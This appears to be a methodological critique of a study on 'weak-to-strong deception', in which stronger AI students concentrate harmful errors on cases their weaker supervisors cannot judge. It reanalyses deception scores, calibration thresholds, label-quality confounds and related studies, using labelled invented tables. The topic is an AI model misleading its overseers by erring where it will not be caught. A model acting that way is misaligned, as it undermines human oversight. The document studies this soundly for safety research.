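Canale also calculates how precisely a given design can measure a slope. The calculation uses $\sigma$, the typical distance of the points from a straight line fitted against the logarithm of model size. With five evenly spaced sizes over two orders of magnitude, the 95% interval for the slope is ±0.87σ around the estimate. It narrows to ±0.63σ with seven sizes over the same range, and to ±0.52σ with eight sizes over 2.2 orders of magnitude.

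The same calculation works for a line fitted to deception scores, where the slope is the rise in the score for each 2.7-fold increase in the student's size (one unit of the natural logarithm). The following half-widths use the models' actual sizes.

| Curve | Students | Half-width of the 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base, reward modelling | 5 | 1.4σ |
| GPT-2 Base, SimPO | 6 | 1.0σ |
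| GPT-2-Large, SimPO | 4 | 3.3σ |
| GPT-2-XL, SimPO | 3 | 16σ |

If the points typically lay 0.05 from the line, the reward-modelling curve for GPT-2 Base would determine the slope to within 0.07, which is enough to detect a substantial rise. The three printed scores for GPT-2-XL's students would determine it only to within 0.8, on a score that can't exceed 1. Two of those students are almost the same size, and three points give very little information about how much the scores scatter. The printed scores are therefore good evidence that Mistral-7B's errors were more concentrated than OPT-2.7B's, but almost no evidence of how fast the score rises with size.

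Yang and colleagues' sample isn't unusually small for the field. Canale surveyed reported trends with scale and found that most involve two to five model sizes within one family. Canale has not carried out the full protocol either, only two reduced versions. The first reanalysed data on training text classifiers to resist attacks, with two seeds for each of eight model sizes, and estimated an exponent for how fast the cost grows with size. The exponent was 0.65 with one seed and 0.55 with the other, and neither seed alone was enough for a verdict under the preregistered rule. The second study used seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly with three seeds each. Its result for one of the risks it measured, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), was still undetermined.

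Better model families were available when Yang and colleagues did their work. Canale points to Pythia, a set of 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data in the same order. A study could use the smallest competent Pythia model as supervisor and the larger ones as students, which would widen the capability gap while keeping the model family and pretraining data the same.

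### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

As of early December 2026, no independent replication of the gap trend appears to have been published. The closest follow-up, by Osooli and colleagues, includes online reinforcement learning, but it varies the training method, not the capability gap. The original paper went through peer review at ICLR, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments.

Other researchers already build on the result. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between language models, cites the rise with the capability gap without qualification. It interprets the rise as suggesting that a difference in intelligence creates conditions that encourage deception. Supporting that causal claim would require experiments that vary capability within a single model family.

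Yang and colleagues released their code and data, and a direct replication would take fairly little compute. The reward-modelling results need only 48 fine-tuning runs: six on correct labels, 14 for reference students and 28 for students with a conflicting goal. Each run is a single pass over a few thousand items, and the largest model has 6.7 billion parameters. Repeating all 48 with five seeds would take 240 short runs, and the repeated reference students would also show how many flips occur without a conflicting goal.

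## Does the score rise only because stronger students know more?

Even if a replication with many seeds confirmed that the score rises with the capability gap, students might not be behaving differently. A more capable student knows more of the test cases that its supervisor doesn't, so the unchecked region is larger. A larger region will contain a larger share of the flips even if the student treats it like the rest of the test set.

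Yang and colleagues suggest that the score might rise because stronger students know more, or because they are more prone to err where the supervisor can't judge. They conclude that the second is probably the main cause.

### Splitting the score into two factors

A case can flip only if the reference student gets it right. Let $n$ be the number of such cases and $u$ the number of them that are unchecked. Let $F$ be the number of flips and $F_u$ the number of unchecked flips. Then

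$$\frac{F_u}{F} = \frac{u}{n} \times \frac{F_u/u}{F/n}$$

or, in words,

$$\text{deception score} = \text{baseline share} \times \frac{\text{flip rate in unchecked cases}}{\text{overall flip rate}}$$

This holds for any set of results, because $u$ and $n$ cancel. The baseline share depends on the models' knowledge and on which cases the reference student gets right. The fraction on the right, which I'll call the concentration ratio, depends on which cases flip under the conflicting goal. A ratio of 2 means that unchecked cases flip twice as often as the average case.

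If flips were random, every case the reference student gets right would be equally likely to flip. The concentration ratio would be about 1, and the score would equal the baseline share. Any rise in the score would then come only from a rise in the baseline share.

The baseline share can grow quickly. Suppose a supervisor knows 80% of the test cases, and three students know all of those and more, 84%, 88% and 92% in total. The unchecked region is then 4%, 8% and 12% of the test set. If the reference students are equally accurate in every region, random flips give scores of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The score triples, although the best student knows only about a tenth more cases than the worst.

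A stronger supervisor shrinks the share of cases that only the student knows. If the student knows 92% of the cases, replacing a supervisor that knows 80% with one that knows 88% cuts that share from 12% to 4%. So random flips could produce both patterns in the reward-modelling experiments, where the score rose with the student's capability and fell with the supervisor's.

Even a high score is hard to interpret without the baseline share. Some of GPT-2 Base's students scored above 0.5 in reward modelling. If GPT-2 Base knew only half the test cases and a student knew nearly all of them, random flips would give a score of about 0.5. An accurate supervisor could still count as knowing only half if many of its correct answers fell below the threshold.

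### A larger share of fewer errors

The score can also rise while the number of unchecked flips falls. In the invented example below, both students face the same 4,000 test cases.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the reference student gets right | 3,200 | 3,600 |
| Unchecked cases among them | 400 | 900 |
| Baseline share | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| All flips | 400 | 160 |
| Unchecked flips | 100 | 80 |
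| Overall flip rate | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| Flip rate in unchecked cases | 25% | 8.9% |
| Concentration ratio | 2 | 2 |
| **Deception score** | **0.25** | **0.50** |
| **Unchecked flips as a share of all test cases** | **2.5%** | **2.0%** |

The score doubles, but the larger student has fewer unchecked flips, and its flip rate in unchecked cases is about a third of the smaller student's. The concentration ratio does not change. The larger student is the better choice, at least on harmlessness.

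The share is still useful. In this example, flips outside the unchecked region fell from 300 to 80, a drop of 73%, while unchecked flips fell by 20%. A developer who judged progress by the errors the supervisor could catch might therefore overestimate how much safer the larger student is. But the frequency of unchecked flips determines how much harm goes unnoticed.

Yang and colleagues' scores measure the share of flips that are unchecked. We can't calculate the frequency of unchecked flips without the total number of flips behind each score, but the scores for GPT-2-XL's students show how far that total would have to fall to offset the rise. Under the explicit conflict, the score rises almost sixfold from OPT-2.7B to Mistral-7B, so Mistral-7B would have fewer unchecked flips only if its total were less than about a sixth of OPT-2.7B's. Under the implicit conflict, the score about doubles,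 so Mistral-7B's total would have to be less than about half of OPT-2.7B's.

A drop to a sixth seems unlikely, so unchecked flips probably became more frequent under the explicit conflict. But a drop to half is quite possible for a more capable student, so we don't know whether unchecked flips became more or less frequent under the implicit conflict.

In reward modelling, the students' high accuracy limits how often unchecked flips can occur. GPT-2-XL's students got at most about 200 cases wrong, so even a score of 0.5 would mean at most about 100 unchecked flips, or 2.5% of the test set.

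The newer measure from Osooli and colleagues is also a share of errors, so it has the same limitation. Across eight settings, which combined four training pipelines with two datasets, it rose with the variance of the student's confidence. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two quantities put the settings in the same order.

They suggest using this variance as an early warning, but part of the correlation follows from how the score is defined. With their main margin of 0.25, an error counts only if the student's confidence is below 0.25. The standard deviation of the student's confidence was about 0.12 in the setting with the lowest score (0.002), so few cases there could have been that far below 0.5. It was about 0.30 in the setting with the highest score (0.457).

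The definition can't fully explain the scores. On one dataset, the student with the highest score (0.162) had less variance than another student that scored 0.073. Osooli and colleagues attribute the difference to where the supervisor was uncertain.

### Did the score outgrow the unchecked region?

To separate their two explanations, Yang and colleagues compared how fast the score and the unchecked region grew across three students, with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor under SimPO. They report that the score grew faster than the region, especially under the explicit conflict, and infer that the region's growth contributed only a limited amount to the score's rise.

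They print the size of the region for each student, so we can estimate the concentration ratio by dividing the score by it.

| Student of GPT-2-XL | Unchecked region as a share of all test cases | Explicit conflict: score | Explicit conflict: ratio | Implicit conflict: score | Implicit conflict: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 2.3 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
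| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 0.58 | 3.4 | 0.40 | 2.4 |

Under the implicit conflict, the ratio is almost constant. The score and the region each grew by a factor of about 2.1, so the growth of the region is enough to account for the whole rise in the score. The score did rise by more in absolute terms, by 0.21 against 0.09, but this always happens when the region grows and the ratio stays constant above 1. For example, if the region grew from 0.10 to 0.20 and the ratio stayed at 2, the score would rise from 0.20 to 0.40.

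The result is different for the explicit conflict, where the score grew by a factor of 5.8. The region contributed a factor of 2.1 and the concentration ratio a factor of 2.7. This gives the paper's argument some support, although the region contributed too much to be called "limited". OPT-2.7B's flips were spread almost randomly, with a score of 0.10 compared with the 0.08 expected from random flips, while Mistral-7B's were clearly concentrated.

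An earlier draft made this comparison only for the explicit conflict, using GPT-2-Large and its four students. The argument fails for the implicit conflict, which the paper describes as the realistic setting.

#### How reliable are these ratios?

The ratios come from the same three students and single runs as the scores. If each score is based on 100 flips, sampling error alone would give the change in the implicit ratio a standard error of about 0.6, so the true ratio could have risen by about 1 between OPT-2.7B and Mistral-7B without being detected. The rise in the explicit ratio is more certain, at more than four times its standard error with 100 flips per score and almost three times with 40.

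The ratios also use a slightly wrong denominator. Yang and colleagues measure the region against all 4,000 test cases, but the baseline share includes only cases the reference student gets right. The reference student probably does worse than average on unchecked cases, because these include cases its supervisor got wrong. If so, the true baseline shares are smaller than the region sizes, and the true ratios are higher.

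This could hide a trend if the correction were larger for stronger students. If each reference student got 200 cases wrong, of which 50 were unchecked for OPT-2.7B and 150 for Mistral-7B, the baseline shares would become 270/3,800 (0.07) and 530/3,800 (0.14). The implicit ratios would then be 2.7 and 2.9, so even a threefold difference in unchecked errors would create only a slight rise.

There is another reason to be careful with a constant ratio. The overall flip rate includes the unchecked cases, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by the baseline share. Using the region sizes as baseline shares, the limit is 12.5 for OPT-2.7B but only 5.9 for Mistral-7B. Comparing the flip rate in unchecked cases with the rate everywhere else avoids this limit. If $b$ is the baseline share and $d$ the deception score, the new ratio is

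$$\frac{d/(1-d)}{b/(1-b)}$$

Using the region sizes again, the ratios are 1.3, 2.9 and 6.7 for the explicit conflict, and 2.7, 2.7 and 3.3 for the implicit one. The implicit ratio now rises a little at the last step, but the difference between 2.7 and 3.3 would be within the range of chance even if each score were based on 500 flips, roughly the most that the accuracies allow. The explicit ratio still more than doubles at each step, so the contrast between the two conflicts remains.

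The rise under the explicit conflict may come from the training objective, which pushes the student more strongly towards harm in cases outside the supervisor's knowledge. A student that fits its training data more closely would also follow this uneven push more closely, so its flips could become more concentrated in those cases as it improved.

### Why might unchecked cases flip more often?

A steady ratio of about 2.4 still means that the flips weren't random. But unchecked cases may flip more often because the reference student is less sure of them. The supervisor's labels are least reliable on these cases, so weak supervision should leave more of them only just above 0.5, as it did with the electricity example.

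Suppose the reference student gets 3,800 cases right, 400 of them with confidence below 0.6. The conflicting goal flips a quarter of these 400 and 1% of the other 3,400, for a total of 134 flips. Now suppose that 380 of the 3,800 cases are unchecked, including 120 of the 400 low-confidence ones. About 33 of the 134 flips will be unchecked, for a score of 0.24. The baseline share is 0.10, so the ratio is 2.4, even though a case's chance of flipping depends only on the reference student's confidence.

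A fairer baseline for the unchecked cases would be other cases in which the reference student was equally confident. If unchecked cases still flipped more often, fragility as measured by confidence couldn't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they could make it without new models, using the confidences they already computed to find the flips.

### Cases that change region as the student improves

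The score can also rise when the errors and the supervisor both stay the same. If neither model knows a case, but the stronger student's ceiling model has a confidence of 0.80 on it where the weaker student's had 0.70, the case becomes unchecked. A flip on that case now adds to the numerator, even though the supervisor is no less able to notice it than before.

For example, suppose the reference student gets 1,000 cases right that the supervisor doesn't know. The conflicting goal flips 100 of these and 100 other cases. If the ceiling model knows 400 of the 1,000, and the flips are spread evenly across the 1,000, then 40 flips count as unchecked and the score is 40/200, or 0.20. If a better ceiling model knows 800, the score is 80/200, or 0.40. In both cases, the supervisor doesn't know half of the flipped cases.

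That half suggests a simpler measure, the share of flips in cases the supervisor doesn't know, whether or not the student knows them. For a given supervisor, these cases are the same for every student, so the measure can't rise just because students know more. Its baseline can still shift a little, since reference students differ in which cases they get right. A clear rise would be much better evidence that errors move to cases the supervisor can't judge.

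Yang and colleagues leave out the cases that neither model knows because an error there may only show that the student lacks the ability to do better, whereas good supervision could have prevented an error in an unchecked case. Leaving those cases out brings their score closer to what they mean by deception. But the score still combines a change in what the student could do with a change in where it errs, and reporting both measures would help to separate them.

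Their scatter plots of the flips for GPT-2-XL's students show the supervisor's confidence on the horizontal axis and the ceiling model's on the vertical axis. The authors describe the flips as gradually shifting and concentrating towards the unchecked region, which is the upper left of the plot. An upward shift means only that the ceiling model has become more confident about the cases that flip. A leftward shift would mean that flips occur more often where the supervisor has low confidence. The plots contain the information needed to separate the two shifts, but the authors don't report them separately.

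### Adding an intermediate model

Yang and colleagues found better evidence against a pure region effect in an experiment they designed as a possible remedy. The supervisor trained a model of intermediate capability, which then trained Mistral-7B. Burns and colleagues had already used this method, called bootstrapping, to improve weak-to-strong training.

The experiment used SimPO and the implicit conflict, and it went as follows:

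1. As in the main experiments, the original supervisor learned from the first set of items and labelled the second.
2. The intermediate model learned from the second set with those labels.
3. The intermediate model then labelled the first set, ignoring the correct labels.
4. Mistral-7B learned from the first set with the intermediate model's labels. The helpfulness data entered only at this stage.

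They tried every model between each supervisor and Mistral-7B as an intermediate, which gave six chains: three for GPT-2-Large, two for GPT-2-XL and one for OPT-2.7B. The deception scores were consistently lower than when the same supervisor taught Mistral-7B directly, and Mistral-7B's accuracy improved. The authors say the method reduces deception "to some extent".

They used the original supervisor and Mistral-7B to decide which cases were unchecked even when they added an intermediate model, so the region of unchecked cases stayed the same. A smaller region therefore can't explain the lower scores.

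The baseline share could still have changed, because a better-taught reference student gets different cases right. But that change probably went the wrong way to explain the result. Better labels should help most where the original supervisor was unreliable, which would make the reference student right on more of the unchecked cases and raise the baseline share. If the score fell anyway, the concentration ratio must have fallen by even more. (This assumes that the authors counted flips against a reference student taught by the same intermediate model, which they don't spell out.)

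So the score depends on how the student was supervised as well as on how much the two models know. This partly supports Yang and colleagues, since the capability gap between Mistral-7B and its immediate teacher was also smaller, but several other things changed at the same time.

The most important alternative explanation is label quality. Their explanation for why an intermediate model lowers the score is that it knows some of the cases the original supervisor didn't, which makes it harder for the student to deceive in those cases. But better labels would also make the student surer of the right answers there, so fewer cases would be fragile enough to flip, and the score would fall even if no student had ever exploited a gap in its teacher's knowledge. Label quality can't just mean the number of wrong labels, since training only on items that the supervisor labelled correctly and confidently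 didn't lower the score. However, that filter also removed every item outside the supervisor's knowledge, whereas an intermediate model can provide better labels for such items.

The training items changed too. Mistral-7B trained on the second set when there was no intermediate model, but on the first set in the chains. The ceiling model that defines what Mistral-7B "knows" had also trained on the first set. Training on the same requests and responses may bring a student closer to its ceiling model, including in the unchecked region, for reasons unrelated to the capability gap.

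A cleaner experiment would have the original supervisor and the intermediate model both label a fresh set of items, then train one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of labels. The researchers could add errors to the intermediate model's labels until both sets were equally accurate. If the intermediate model's student still had the lower concentration ratio, label accuracy couldn't be the reason. But this would only compare teachers for one fixed student. To find out whether stronger students concentrate their errors more, the researchers would have to vary the student and report the ratio for each one.

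## Could confidence thresholds or the supervisor's own mistakes produce the trend?

The concentration ratio could rise steadily with the student's capability even if the student doesn't exploit its supervisor's ignorance. Whether a case counts as unchecked depends on how confident two models are, and confidence can change with model size for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The supervisor also mislabels some of the cases it doesn't know, so the student might err on them because it learned the wrong answers. Or the labels might leave the student only slightly favoring the right answer, so that any disturbance makes it err.

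### What does a confidence of 0.75 mean?

In reward modelling, a confidence of 0.75 is at least meant to be a probability. A model that perfectly minimised the training loss would be right on about three quarters of the items it gave that confidence.

SimPO offers no such guarantee. The confidence there comes from the preferred response's lead in average log-probability per token, and reaching a cut-off $T$ requires a lead of

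$$\ln\frac{T}{1-T}$$

A threshold of $T = 0.75$ requires a lead of ln 3, or about 1.10. With the settings that Yang and colleagues used (a margin of 1.0 and a scaling factor of 2.0), SimPO's target is a lead of only 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.62. A model could meet that target on every item and still have none of them counted as "known". Whether its confidence passes 0.75 depends partly on how far training pushes it beyond the target. That could easily vary with model size when every model gets the same learning rate and number of updates.

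Under DPO, the constant that Yang and colleagues chose also affects which cases count as known. They divided total log-probabilities by 50, so a case counts as known when the preferred response leads by about 55. Dividing by 100 would have doubled the required lead, which is the same as keeping 50 and raising the cut-off to 0.90. Dividing by 25 would have halved it, which is the same as lowering the cut-off to 0.63. They acknowledge that choosing the constant amounts to choosing a threshold.

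They reply that the threshold makes little difference. They recalculated the scores with thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, and report that individual scores changed slightly but still rose with the capability gap. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the choice of 0.75. The recalculation covered reward modelling and SimPO but not DPO, where the same range of thresholds would correspond to constants from about 39 to 79.

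However, each recalculation applied one cut-off to all the models, so it can't rule out a difference between models in how confidence relates to knowledge. Suppose one model's leads follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second model's leads are 1.5 times as large. Both models rank the cases identically and get 84% of them right.

| Cut-off | Lead required | Known to the first model | Known to the second model |
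|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 56% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 46% | 61% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 35% | 53% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 23% | 44% |

The second model appears to know more at every cut-off. If larger students' confidences were stretched like this, their unchecked regions would grow, and the trend would remain whatever threshold was applied to all of them.

Some evidence suggests that calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) varies with model size on this task. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained reward models on the same harmlessness dataset, using the four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. Stronger students tended to have a larger calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. But this measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence, which would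 enlarge the unchecked region, from underconfidence, which would shrink it. The result is also about weakly supervised students, whereas the ceiling models determine the regions.

Preference training is another reason to doubt a fixed confidence cut-off. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant overconfidence after DPO, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and learning from human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. But overconfidence could produce the trend only if it grew with the student's capability.

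I suspect calibration matters more for the implicit conflict than for the explicit one. Stretched confidences raise the score mainly by enlarging the unchecked region, and dividing the score by the region's size removes much of that effect. Under the implicit conflict, the scores of GPT-2-XL's students grew about as fast as the region, so stretching could explain part of the rise. Stretching is a poor explanation for the rise under the explicit conflict, where the score grew much faster than the region.

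A simple check would be to rescale each model's confidences on held-out items so that the model is right on three quarters of the items where its confidence is 0.75. This needs no further training of the language models. If the unchecked region still grew as much after rescaling, calibration would not explain the growth.

### Learning the supervisor's wrong answers

The cases unknown to a supervisor include some that it labels correctly but with low confidence and others that it labels wrongly. Yang and colleagues concede that, without a conflicting goal, they can't distinguish copying the wrong labels from deception.

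Adding a conflicting goal doesn't fully remove the problem. A student can partly learn a supervisor's mistake and still answer correctly, until the conflicting goal tips it into answering incorrectly. Yao and colleagues found that students on this dataset keep learning such mistakes if training continues. With more passes over GPT-2 Base's labels, GPT-2-XL's accuracy eventually fell below GPT-2 Base's own 90.95%.

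#### Training only on correct, confident labels

Yang and colleagues tested whether removing the supervisor's mistakes would lower the deception score. They used SimPO with the implicit conflict and kept only the items where the supervisor gave the correct answer a confidence of at least 0.75. The number of items left varied by supervisor, so they reduced the helpfulness data to match each time. They didn't run the test with the explicit conflict because they expected the filter to work there. They reasoned that the student would seldom get such items wrong in training, so the reward for harm would seldom apply.

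The filter did little to reduce the scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that students must have some deeper way of detecting their supervisors' knowledge, perhaps from how many items they receive in each subject area.

The result is evidence against the simplest version of the wrong-label explanation, because the filtered harmlessness data contained no wrong labels. It is much weaker evidence for a deeper mechanism, because the filter also left the student with no training on the kind of case in which the researchers then looked for errors.

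A filter like this can make the training questions easier and less varied. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor answer each math question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers were most consistent. As they tightened the filter, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. Moderate filtering improved the students' performance considerably, but stricter filtering eventually reduced it, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the loss of hard and varied questions.

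Something similar could have happened in the deception experiment. Removing wrong labels may have made some unchecked cases safer while the loss of training examples made others more fragile, so the score changed little. A better test would drop only the items that the supervisor labelled wrongly and keep those it labelled correctly with low confidence. SimPO trains the student only on the order of the two responses, so a correct label with a confidence of 0.55 is as useful as one with 0.95. A control student would be trained with the same number of items removed at random.

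#### Giving doubtful labels less weight

In a second test, on reward modelling with the implicit conflict, Yang and colleagues kept all the items but gave less weight to those on which the supervisor was unsure. Each item's weight was $|2q - 1|$, where $q$ is the supervisor's confidence in the preferred response, so the weight is 0 when $q$ is 0.5 and 1 when the supervisor is certain. They found that the weighting had only a limited effect on the deception score.

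The weighting does not filter out confident mistakes. A supervisor that gives the right answer a confidence of 0.05 is badly wrong, but its label still gets a weight of 0.9. So this test addresses doubtful labels but does not measure how much damage confidently wrong ones do.

### Separating an unsure supervisor from a mistaken one

Osooli and colleagues measured doubt and error separately. They used Llama models for both the supervisor, with three billion parameters, and the student, with eight billion. They used two datasets of paired responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with 5,000 items to train the supervisor, 5,000 for it to label and 5,000 for testing. They averaged results over three random seeds.

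They trained each model by either imitation or reinforcement learning, which gives four combinations of supervisor and student. In imitation, the model learns to write the preferred responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and a reward model scores them. The student's reward model learned from the supervisor's labels.

The blind-spot score counts the student's confident errors only where the supervisor is unsure. At the main setting, the student makes a confident error when its confidence in the correct answer is below 0.25. A broader score also includes confident errors where the supervisor's confidence in the correct answer is 0.25 or less. Subtracting the blind-spot score from the broader score gives the share of errors in which both models were confidently wrong.

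| Dataset | Supervisor's training | Student's training | Blind-spot score | Broader score | Both confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | Reinforcement | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.457 | 0.486 | 0.029 |
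| HH-RLHF | Imitation | Imitation | 0.023 | 0.138 | 0.115 |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | Reinforcement | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.076 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.040 | 0.132 | 0.092 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 0.073 | 0.300 | 0.227 |

In six of the eight settings, shared confident errors outnumbered blind-spot errors. The student may have inherited the shared errors, although two Llama models could also have picked up the same mistake in pretraining. Either way, a category that combines cases where the supervisor is unsure with cases where it is wrong, as Yang and colleagues' does, can consist largely of the supervisor's own errors. The proportions won't carry over directly to their results, because they count only flips, but their data would be easy to split the same way.

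On PKU-SafeRLHF, the blind-spot score was highest when the supervisor and student were both trained by reinforcement learning. On HH-RLHF, it was highest when the supervisor was trained by imitation and the student by reinforcement learning. Osooli and colleagues repeated the comparison with margins from 0.10 to 0.49, and each dataset's highest-scoring setting stayed the same. They take the difference between the datasets to mean that the supervisor's training affects where its blind spots are.

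Removing the setting with the extreme score of 0.457 lowers the correlation between the blind-spot score and the variance of the student's confidence only slightly, from 0.929 to 0.893. For the broader score, the correlation was 1.

This variance is probably close to the ordinary spread of confidence across test cases, although Osooli and colleagues estimated it from three repeats of the labelling procedure and describe it as different. A separate table gives the setting with the 0.457 score a standard deviation of only 0.117 across test cases, around a mean of 0.502. With so little spread, at most about 18% of cases could have a confidence below 0.25, but the score implies at least 21%. The rows are probably in the wrong order, because if the four rows for each dataset are read in reverse, every standard deviation comes within 0.01 of the square root of the corresponding variance. So the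 correlation is partly built into the score.

The students' low accuracy is a more serious problem. They got between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test cases wrong, so their accuracy was between 44% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%. By this measure, they had hardly learned to tell the safer response from the other. A student that guessed at random but was very confident could get a high blind-spot score with any supervisor that was usually unsure. Without a ceiling model, we can't use the score to tell that student from one that could have done better.

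All eight settings also use the same pair of models. With the capability gap fixed, the experiments neither support nor contradict the trend.

### Answers that were barely right

The thin-margin explanation is harder to dismiss. Unchecked cases may flip more often because weak labels leave the reference student right by only a small margin in many of them.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, proved that the more confident two models are, the more their outputs must differ for them to disagree. They also measured how often image classifiers disagree when they differ only in the randomness of training. On one standard dataset, models with 94% accuracy disagreed on 5.7% of the images. The rate was 2.6% for correctly classified images and 54% for misclassified ones.

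At a rate of 2.6%, retraining alone would flip about 100 of 3,800 correct answers. This is a rough estimate because these classifiers were trained from scratch, while Yang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models. But *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that individual predictions of fine-tuned language models also vary significantly with the seed, even where overall accuracy might suggest stability.

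*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also shows that DPO struggles to correct a model's ranking of two responses if the model starts with even a mild preference for the wrong one. In Yang and colleagues' procedure, the student first learns to write whichever responses the supervisor chose. The student may therefore begin DPO preferring the wrong response on the kinds of request where the supervisor often chooses badly, and end with at best a slight preference for the right one.

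#### Could thin margins produce a rising ratio?

Thin margins could also explain a rise in the concentration ratio, which a growing unchecked region can't. A more capable student may become more confident in the cases its supervisor labels well, while faulty labels keep its confidence low in many unchecked cases. In the invented example below, the flip rate in unchecked cases is the same for both students.

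| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked cases the reference student gets right | 300 | 600 |
| Flip rate in those cases | 10% | 10% |
| Other cases the reference student gets right | 3,300 | 3,100 |
| Flip rate in those cases | 5% | 2% |
| Unchecked flips out of all flips | 30 of 195 | 60 of 122 |
| **Deception score** | **0.15** | **0.49** |
| **Concentration ratio** | **1.8** | **3.0** |

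The larger student is no more likely to fail in an unchecked case, but a larger share of its errors occur there because it makes fewer errors elsewhere. The remaining errors would still be a safety problem, since the supervisor couldn't reliably notice them, but the remedy would be better labels rather than a way to catch deceptive students.

#### Comparing cases with equal margins

One could test this explanation by comparing unchecked cases with other cases in which the reference student was equally confident. If the unchecked cases still flipped more often, and the difference grew with the student's capability, Yang and colleagues' interpretation would have much stronger support. Matching cases by the reference student's confidence shouldn't hide a student that gives up harmlessness to gain another reward, because the reference student had no other reward to pursue.

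Yang and colleagues' confidence plots can't provide this comparison because they omit the reference student's confidence. The electricity case would appear near the top of such a plot, at 0.99, but the plot wouldn't show that the reference student was almost undecided, at 0.53. That is the only confidence the paper reports for a reference student.

Confidence is also an imperfect measure of fragility. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of chemistry classifiers on different resamplings of the same data. On average, the two classifiers differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. On every dataset, retraining a model once and measuring how its predictions changed was a better guide to which ones would flip than the original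 model's uncertainty.

Researchers could therefore train several reference students without a conflicting goal, measure how readily each case flips, and match the unchecked cases with checked cases that flip as readily. The implicit conflict suits this test better, because the explicit reward for harm is already strongest on items outside the supervisor's knowledge.

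## Do other studies find more hidden failure as the gap widens?

Those tests would show whether the trend holds in Yang and colleagues' own set-up. Other researchers have widened the gap between supervisor and supervised in different ways, and their results conflict. This is partly because some measure a rate of failure and others a share, and the rate can fall while the share rises.

### Larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors

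The original weak-to-strong experiments (Burns et al., December 2023) used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, so some of the capability gaps were very wide. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions (on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment), chess puzzles, and the private dataset that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

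The effect of a larger student on PGR depended on the task.

| Task | PGR as the student grew | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Rose | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Fell | Sometimes above 40% across small gaps, near zero with the smallest supervisors |
| Reward modelling | Stayed low | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

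If PGR stays at 10% as the accuracy gap widens, the shortfall still grows. Suppose a supervisor scores 65%. A student with a ceiling of 75% then reaches 66%, 9 points below its ceiling. A larger student with a ceiling of 85% reaches 67%, 18 points below its ceiling. Even on the language questions, a rise in PGR from 20% to 50% would leave a larger shortfall if the accuracy gap grew to more than 1.6 times its original size. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to what Yang and colleagues studied.

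Students also overfitted to their supervisors' labels when the gap was large. In reward modelling, students only slightly larger than their supervisors usually improved throughout training, but with a large gap, a student's true accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping each student when its true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language questions, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

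Yet Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated a smaller share of their supervisors' wrong answers on the test cases. This surprised the researchers, because the training rewarded every student for matching its supervisor and the larger ones had more capacity to do it.

The two findings are compatible because the one on overfitting concerns a single student at different points in training, while the one on copying concerns finished students of different sizes. A large student might copy 30% of the supervisor's errors halfway through training and 40% at the end, and still copy fewer than a small student that finishes at 60%.

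If a question has two possible answers and the supervisor gets it wrong, the student is wrong only when it gives the same answer. The copying rate is therefore also the student's error rate on those questions. The supervisor never "knows" these questions in Yang and colleagues' sense, so by this measure, failure where the supervisor can't judge becomes less common as the gap widens.

#### How the deception score can rise anyway

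The copying rate and the deception score measure different things, so they needn't move together. Less copying can even raise the deception score, because each error that the student doesn't copy is one more right answer that a conflicting goal could make wrong.

In the invented example below, the unchecked cases are the 400 that the supervisor gets wrong. Of these cases, the conflicting goal makes the student get wrong a tenth of the ones that the reference student gets right.

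| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor errors that the reference student copies | 240 (60%) | 160 (40%) |
| Unchecked cases that the reference student gets right | 160 | 240 |
| Unchecked flips | 16 | 24 |
| Flips elsewhere | 80 | 40 |
| **Deception score** | **0.17** | **0.38** |
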